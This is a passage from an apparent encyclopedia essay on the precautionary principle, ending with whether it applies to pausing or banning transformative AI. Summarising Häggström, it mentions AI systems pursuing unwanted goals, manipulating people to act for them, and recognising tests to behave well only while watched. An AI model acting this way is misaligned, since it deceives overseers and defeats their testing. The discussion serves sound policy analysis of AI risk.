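The gains condition also requires more information than maximin, which needs only a ranking of outcomes. The economist David Kelsey pointed out that calling a gain large or small is meaningless if outcomes are only ranked. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually judge the sizes at least roughly, and he bases his own modified rule on this. Under his rule, regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating it.

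Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. If a ban means neither gain nor loss, maximin favours a ban. Sunstein would allow the technology, because a $10 million loss is tolerable and the possible benefit is huge. He would follow maximin when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar and the precaution isn't ruinously expensive. An earlier article, *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020), calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general and warns that regulation can prevent "miracles", extraordinary benefits of low or unknown probability.

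Gardiner could agree about the technology, which meets neither his gains condition nor his unacceptable-outcome condition. Sunstein says he builds on Rawls and Gardiner, and his rule differs from theirs mainly in emphasis. Sunstein asks regulators to weigh the size of the possible gains directly, including gains that would make a catastrophic risk worth taking.

### Many kinds of precaution, many hazards and one budget

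In *There is no core to precaution*, Mariam Thalos bases her case against a single rule on navigation, where people take different precautions at different stages, from confronting a problem to resolving it. A captain in fog, for instance, may slow down, post a lookout and keep fuel in reserve. Nobody can rank such practices by strength, so Thalos also rejects Gardiner's attempt to place his principle between the weak and strong versions. This is a good argument against treating maximin as the essence of precaution. It is less effective against Gardiner's claim that the principle fits certain important cases, because the captain may still have to choose between two routes after taking every other precaution.

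Sunstein's objection about budgets is more serious for anyone who wants to use the principle as policy. Suppose a society faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards whose probabilities it knows, some as high as 90 per cent. It can eliminate any of them, but each is expensive to eliminate. If it follows maximin, it will address the catastrophes first, and paying to remove even one might leave no money for a hazard that is almost certain to occur. Removing one catastrophe wouldn't even improve the worst case if another equally bad one remained possible.

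Gardiner could answer that the gains condition applies to the combined cost of all the precautions. If each precaution costs 1 per cent of national income, people might hardly miss the money for one, but a hundred would use up the entire income. The condition can therefore hold for each precaution separately and fail for all of them together. Read this way, the principle doesn't require a society to bankrupt itself, but it doesn't help the society decide which precautions to buy.

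Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, finds a similar problem even with a single threat, if that threat is human extinction. Investigating a danger takes money and delays any benefits the activity might bring, and Munthe counts both as part of the "price of precaution". People eventually stop investigating an ordinary danger because reaching a decision matters more than further certainty. But further certainty always seems worth pursuing when extinction is at stake, so the threat could swallow every available resource like a black hole. Munthe finds Gardiner's approach not specific enough to set a limit.

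Munthe considers two ways to set a limit on precaution. People could identify an option that is good enough by some absolute standard, such as studying a new crop for a fair period and then deciding, and treat anything more demanding as much harder to justify. But nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough. Munthe slightly prefers fixing a project's end points in advance, for psychological reasons. People are reluctant to begin vague, open-ended tasks, and once they have begun they keep finding reasons to continue. The end points can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they are sensibly placed. They would also help with Sunstein's budget, but Gardiner's principle doesn't supply the grounds for choosing them.

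### Giving the worst case extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, starts from the observation that two people can agree on every value and probability and still reasonably disagree about whether to gamble, because one of them cares more about avoiding the worst. For a gamble with two outcomes, where *p* is the chance of the better one, her formula is:

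value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, the formula gives the expected utility. A cautious person might use *p*², which gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose she can choose between 95 for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of 110 and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so she values the gamble at 0.81 × 110, or 89.1, and refuses it, although its expected utility is 99. If the prize rises to 130, she values the gamble at 105.3 and accepts. Someone following maximin would refuse the gamble however large the prize, because the worst outcome is still nothing.

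The difference matters for policies that make a disaster less likely without ruling it out. In Buchak's simplified climate example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, and strict limits reduce this to 1 per cent. For future people, drastic warming has a utility of −10,000 under either policy. Without it, their utility is 500 if emissions were unrestricted and 0 if they were limited. Expected utility is slightly higher for unrestricted emissions, at −25 against −100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the limits are clearly better, at about −199 against −524. Maximin ranks the policies equally because they have the same worst outcome, even though the disaster is five times as likely with unrestricted emissions.

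Buchak thinks defenders of maximin face a dilemma. If they keep the gains condition, the rule doesn't apply to most policy decisions, where the differences between the better outcomes matter. If they drop it, the rule ignores those differences. She also considers maximin too cautious to be reasonable, and tentatively suggests giving the worse half of the possible outcomes at most about five times as much weight as the better half.

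Buchak does want policy to come close to that limit when the people at risk can't be consulted. A driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission before driving, but doesn't need permission to arrive late after fixing the belts. Buchak argues that since nobody knows how future people feel about risk, governments should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This gives her a moral argument for precaution that doesn't depend on anyone caring little for the gains.

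Buchak's rule also avoids an objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argued in 2006 that precautionary principles conflict with other norms of rational choice. Her rule satisfies those norms provided that moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always improves a gamble. Peterson's result may matter less where Gardiner's principle is meant to apply. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem disputes the result, largely because he thinks Peterson's assumptions about uncertainty and preference are too restrictive.

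Buchak's rule requires probabilities, and she leaves open how a group should proceed when these are imprecise or disputed. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that caution about risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than pessimism about unknown probabilities. A trusted range may be enough to apply her rule. The cautious person above should take the gamble on 130 whenever her chance of winning exceeds about 85.5 per cent, so she should take it if the range is 88 to 95 per cent. If she knows only that the chance lies between 75 and 95 per cent, she still has to decide which figure to use, and choosing the lowest would bring back some of maximin's pessimism.

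## Whether transformative AI meets the conditions

Transformative AI means AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, including AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Gardiner's 2006 examples were environmental. Sunstein has since discussed AI alongside Gardiner's principle, but he does not check whether AI meets each condition. Most other writers on AI risk ask how much danger is worth accepting and do not use Rawls's conditions, so applying the principle to AI means borrowing arguments made for other purposes.

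Whether transformative AI meets the conditions depends on which options people compare. Developers could continue at full speed or pause until there is good evidence that more powerful systems are safe, or governments could ban such systems permanently. A pause gives up some years of benefits, while a ban gives up all of them.

### Whether anyone knows the odds

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, but more than a third of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and forecasters with strong track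 records put it at 0.38 per cent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström judges the current risk to be well above 10 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

These figures are answers to somewhat different questions, but that explains only part of the spread. Sunstein doubts that any of them has a basis. He asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Nobody can answer from past frequencies, and he thinks a Bayesian's answer would have no better basis. He is equally wary of reasoning that AI will be harmless because earlier technologies were.

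Another reason to distrust a single number is that the probability of catastrophe may not be fixed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. If so, full speed and a careful pause have different probabilities of catastrophe, and an estimate that does not specify the policy is of little use for choosing between them.

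AI therefore meets the probability condition more clearly than climate change now does. A government that has to choose between the forecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and an individual's estimate of 20 per cent has good reason to discount both. Someone who has studied the evidence and trusts her own estimate of 20 per cent will disagree that AI meets the condition so clearly.

### Whether the threat is realistic

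Häggström's basic argument for taking the threat from AI seriously is that people can build machines far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, and that such machines may pursue their own goals unless developers work out how to align them with human values. The threat passes Shue's test only if it has a known mechanism and there are signs that the conditions for that mechanism are building up.

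By August 2025, Häggström could cite some evidence of both. Researchers had found AI systems behaving in badly misaligned ways, in the laboratory and in ordinary use, despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Language models could complete increasingly difficult tasks, and this difficulty, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had been growing exponentially. Developers were also giving AI agents access to tools on the internet. He argues that even without robots, an AI could act in the physical world by manipulating people into working for it.

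Such misbehaviour is far less serious than the end of civilisation, but it supports the second part of the argument, that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not want.

None of the models released by then had caused a society-wide disaster. Häggström attributes this mainly to their limited capabilities, not to the quality of the developers' safety tests. That explanation stops applying as capabilities grow, and Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. So a catastrophe caused by future models may meet the realism condition even if one caused by existing models does not, and all three options concern future models.

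### What a pause or a ban would give up

Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against caring little about those gains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

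His simplest model counts only people alive today. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent.

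This is the break-even probability for launching now rather than never. Under the same assumptions, it is very different if the alternative is a ten-year pause. With a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant death rate, one person in forty dies each year, so about 78 per cent of people would survive the pause. If the pause makes the launch perfectly safe, people can expect about 9 years of life during it and 0.78 × 1,400, or about 1,090, after it, for a total of about 1,099. The break-even probability is then (1,400 − 1,099) / 1,400, or 21.5 per cent.

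| Alternative to launching now | Expected years of life | Break-even risk of launching now |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 40 | 97.1% |
| Ten-year pause, then a safe launch | 1,099 | 21.5% |
| One-year pause, then a safe launch | 1,366 | 2.4% |

If a 5 per cent risk remained after a ten-year pause, the break-even risk for that pause would rise to about 25 per cent. The constant death rate, however, overstates how many people would die during a short pause. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, whereas the 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites comes to about 62 million. With the actual number of deaths, the break-even risk for a one-year pause would be below 1 per cent.

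So on these assumptions, the gains condition fails badly for a ban. It comes much closer to holding for a short pause, at least on Gardiner's looser wording, which lets people compare the forgone gains with the catastrophe. It still fails for a patient who will die during the pause, because playing safe does not guarantee her an outcome she can accept, as in the encyclopedia's example of the risky operation.

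Bostrom has warned against reading the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable level of risk. It is only the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy. The model behind it leaves out how the benefits and deaths are distributed, and it counts the 1,400th year of life as worth as much as the 40th. His more elaborate models correct for some of this. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system.

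Even so, Bostrom's delays can end before there is good evidence of safety. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, his basic timing formula puts the best launch date almost nine years away. The chance that launching then would kill everyone is still about 32 per cent.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves that analysis for later work, but Häggström thinks a paper that might influence policymakers should not postpone it. He also thinks that Bostrom misjudges what people want, and that few would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. In any case, he argues, developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population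 before taking such a step, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

The consent objection is the hardest to answer with a better model, because raising someone's life expectancy does not give anyone permission to risk that person's life. The objection applies less clearly to a choice between a pause and a ban, since people who would die waiting have not consented to a ban either.

The economist Charles Jones separates two kinds of benefit that Bostrom's argument combines. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines a society deciding whether to adopt AI that carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Without the AI, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits. The higher the risk aversion, the faster the well-being gained from extra consumption falls as people get richer.

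| Benefit of AI | Risk aversion 1.01 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and life expectancy of 200 | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little in the middle column because well-being has a ceiling there. Jones values a year of life in the United States at six times a year's consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, that already puts the average American at six-sevenths of the ceiling, and ordinary growth would supply part of the rest without AI. Longer lives, by contrast, directly offset the danger of dying.

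Jones's result makes the gains condition precise. If AI offered only wealth, people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would come close to meeting the condition, even when the alternative is a ban. They would still need to know whether the risk was above or below a few per cent, and expert estimates disagree on this. If AI also doubled the length of life, they would care a great deal about losing that gain.

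In Jones's model, giving future generations more weight can make caution more or less attractive. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, giving them more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because future people would live longer too. But Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. A successful pause would still allow future generations to exist and to live longer, so the result is a much stronger argument against a ban than against a pause.

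Some precautions cost far less than either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. Spending of that size easily meets the gains condition, provided it makes AI safer.

If a ban on transformative AI has a less bad worst case than either a pause or full-speed development, maximin selects the ban. But people care very much about what they could gain above the minimum a ban guarantees, so Gardiner's gains condition fails and his principle does not apply. The principle can support a pause over full speed only after people have rejected a ban for some other reason, such as the permanent loss of AI's benefits.

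### Whether a pause secures an acceptable minimum

A pause in AI development has its own worst cases. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could backfire. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that developers make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ends. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes. Countries that accuse each other of cheating on a treaty might come into conflict, and enforcing the treaty might require a system of control that becomes totalitarian.

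These outcomes have to pass the same test of realism as an AI takeover. The sudden leap passes fairly easily, because its mechanism is simple and chips improve anyway, while global totalitarianism depends on a longer chain of political events. The leap is also more damaging to the argument, because it could end in the same catastrophe as developing AI at full speed. Maximin would then rank a pause and full speed equally, as it does the two policies in Buchak's climate example.

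The condition for ending a pause is another weak point. Häggström argues that developers' tests cannot supply good evidence of safety, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well only for its duration. He calls such testing "largely circular", because testers can trust the results only if the model is not deceiving them. If nobody ever finds better evidence, a pause that ends only when the evidence is good becomes a ban, with the same losses.

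A pause by a single developer achieves even less. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He considered this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, partly because the company's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

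Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that this would delay development by at most 84 days over six generations of models. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should abandon the project, whatever its rivals do.

Others doubt that it would help for one company to stop on its own. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes the writer Scott Alexander's alternative, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and spend their lead on safety before releasing anything. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same as racing to dominate the technology. Maximin is of little use to a single company here, because whether it stops or continues, the worst realistic outcome is that someone builds a system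 nobody can control.

A company might still have a good reason to stop if others could follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which a developer halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody joins it. This limits what the company loses, but the case for it depends on the probability of persuading rivals, which maximin does not take into account.

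A pause that binds every serious developer therefore fits Gardiner's principle best. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause at once and try to negotiate one, then resume as slowly as possible if China refused. This plan secures the minimum only if the negotiations succeed.

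The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Their version of the principle is closer to the Rio Declaration's than to Gardiner's, because it forbids using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. A duty to regulate could support a joint pause, but does not by itself require one.

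### One release or the whole series

Companies release AI models one at a time, and the danger of each release may look negligible. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Johanna Thoma to show how this can defeat a precautionary rule against policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Each slightly more advanced model adds too little risk to trigger the rule, although the whole series adds enough. The threshold is also vague, so no single release clearly crosses it. The rule does not specify whether to judge releases separately or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge them separately.

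The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent.

Vredenburgh adds that danger can build up even when no single AI system is dangerous. For example, banks can run down their reserves for years while the financial system still absorbs shocks, until one causes a crisis. AI systems used throughout the economy, government and the armed forces might weaken society in a similar way.

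Gardiner's principle differs from the rule Vredenburgh criticises because it sets no threshold of likelihood beyond requiring that the threat be realistic. But the scope of the decision still affects whether its conditions are met. For a single release, the gains condition is easy to meet, because most people lose little by waiting a few months for a slightly better model, though the threat from that one model may not be credible. The threat from the whole series of releases is much more credible, but the gains condition is then hard to meet because the benefits at stake include cures and longer lives.
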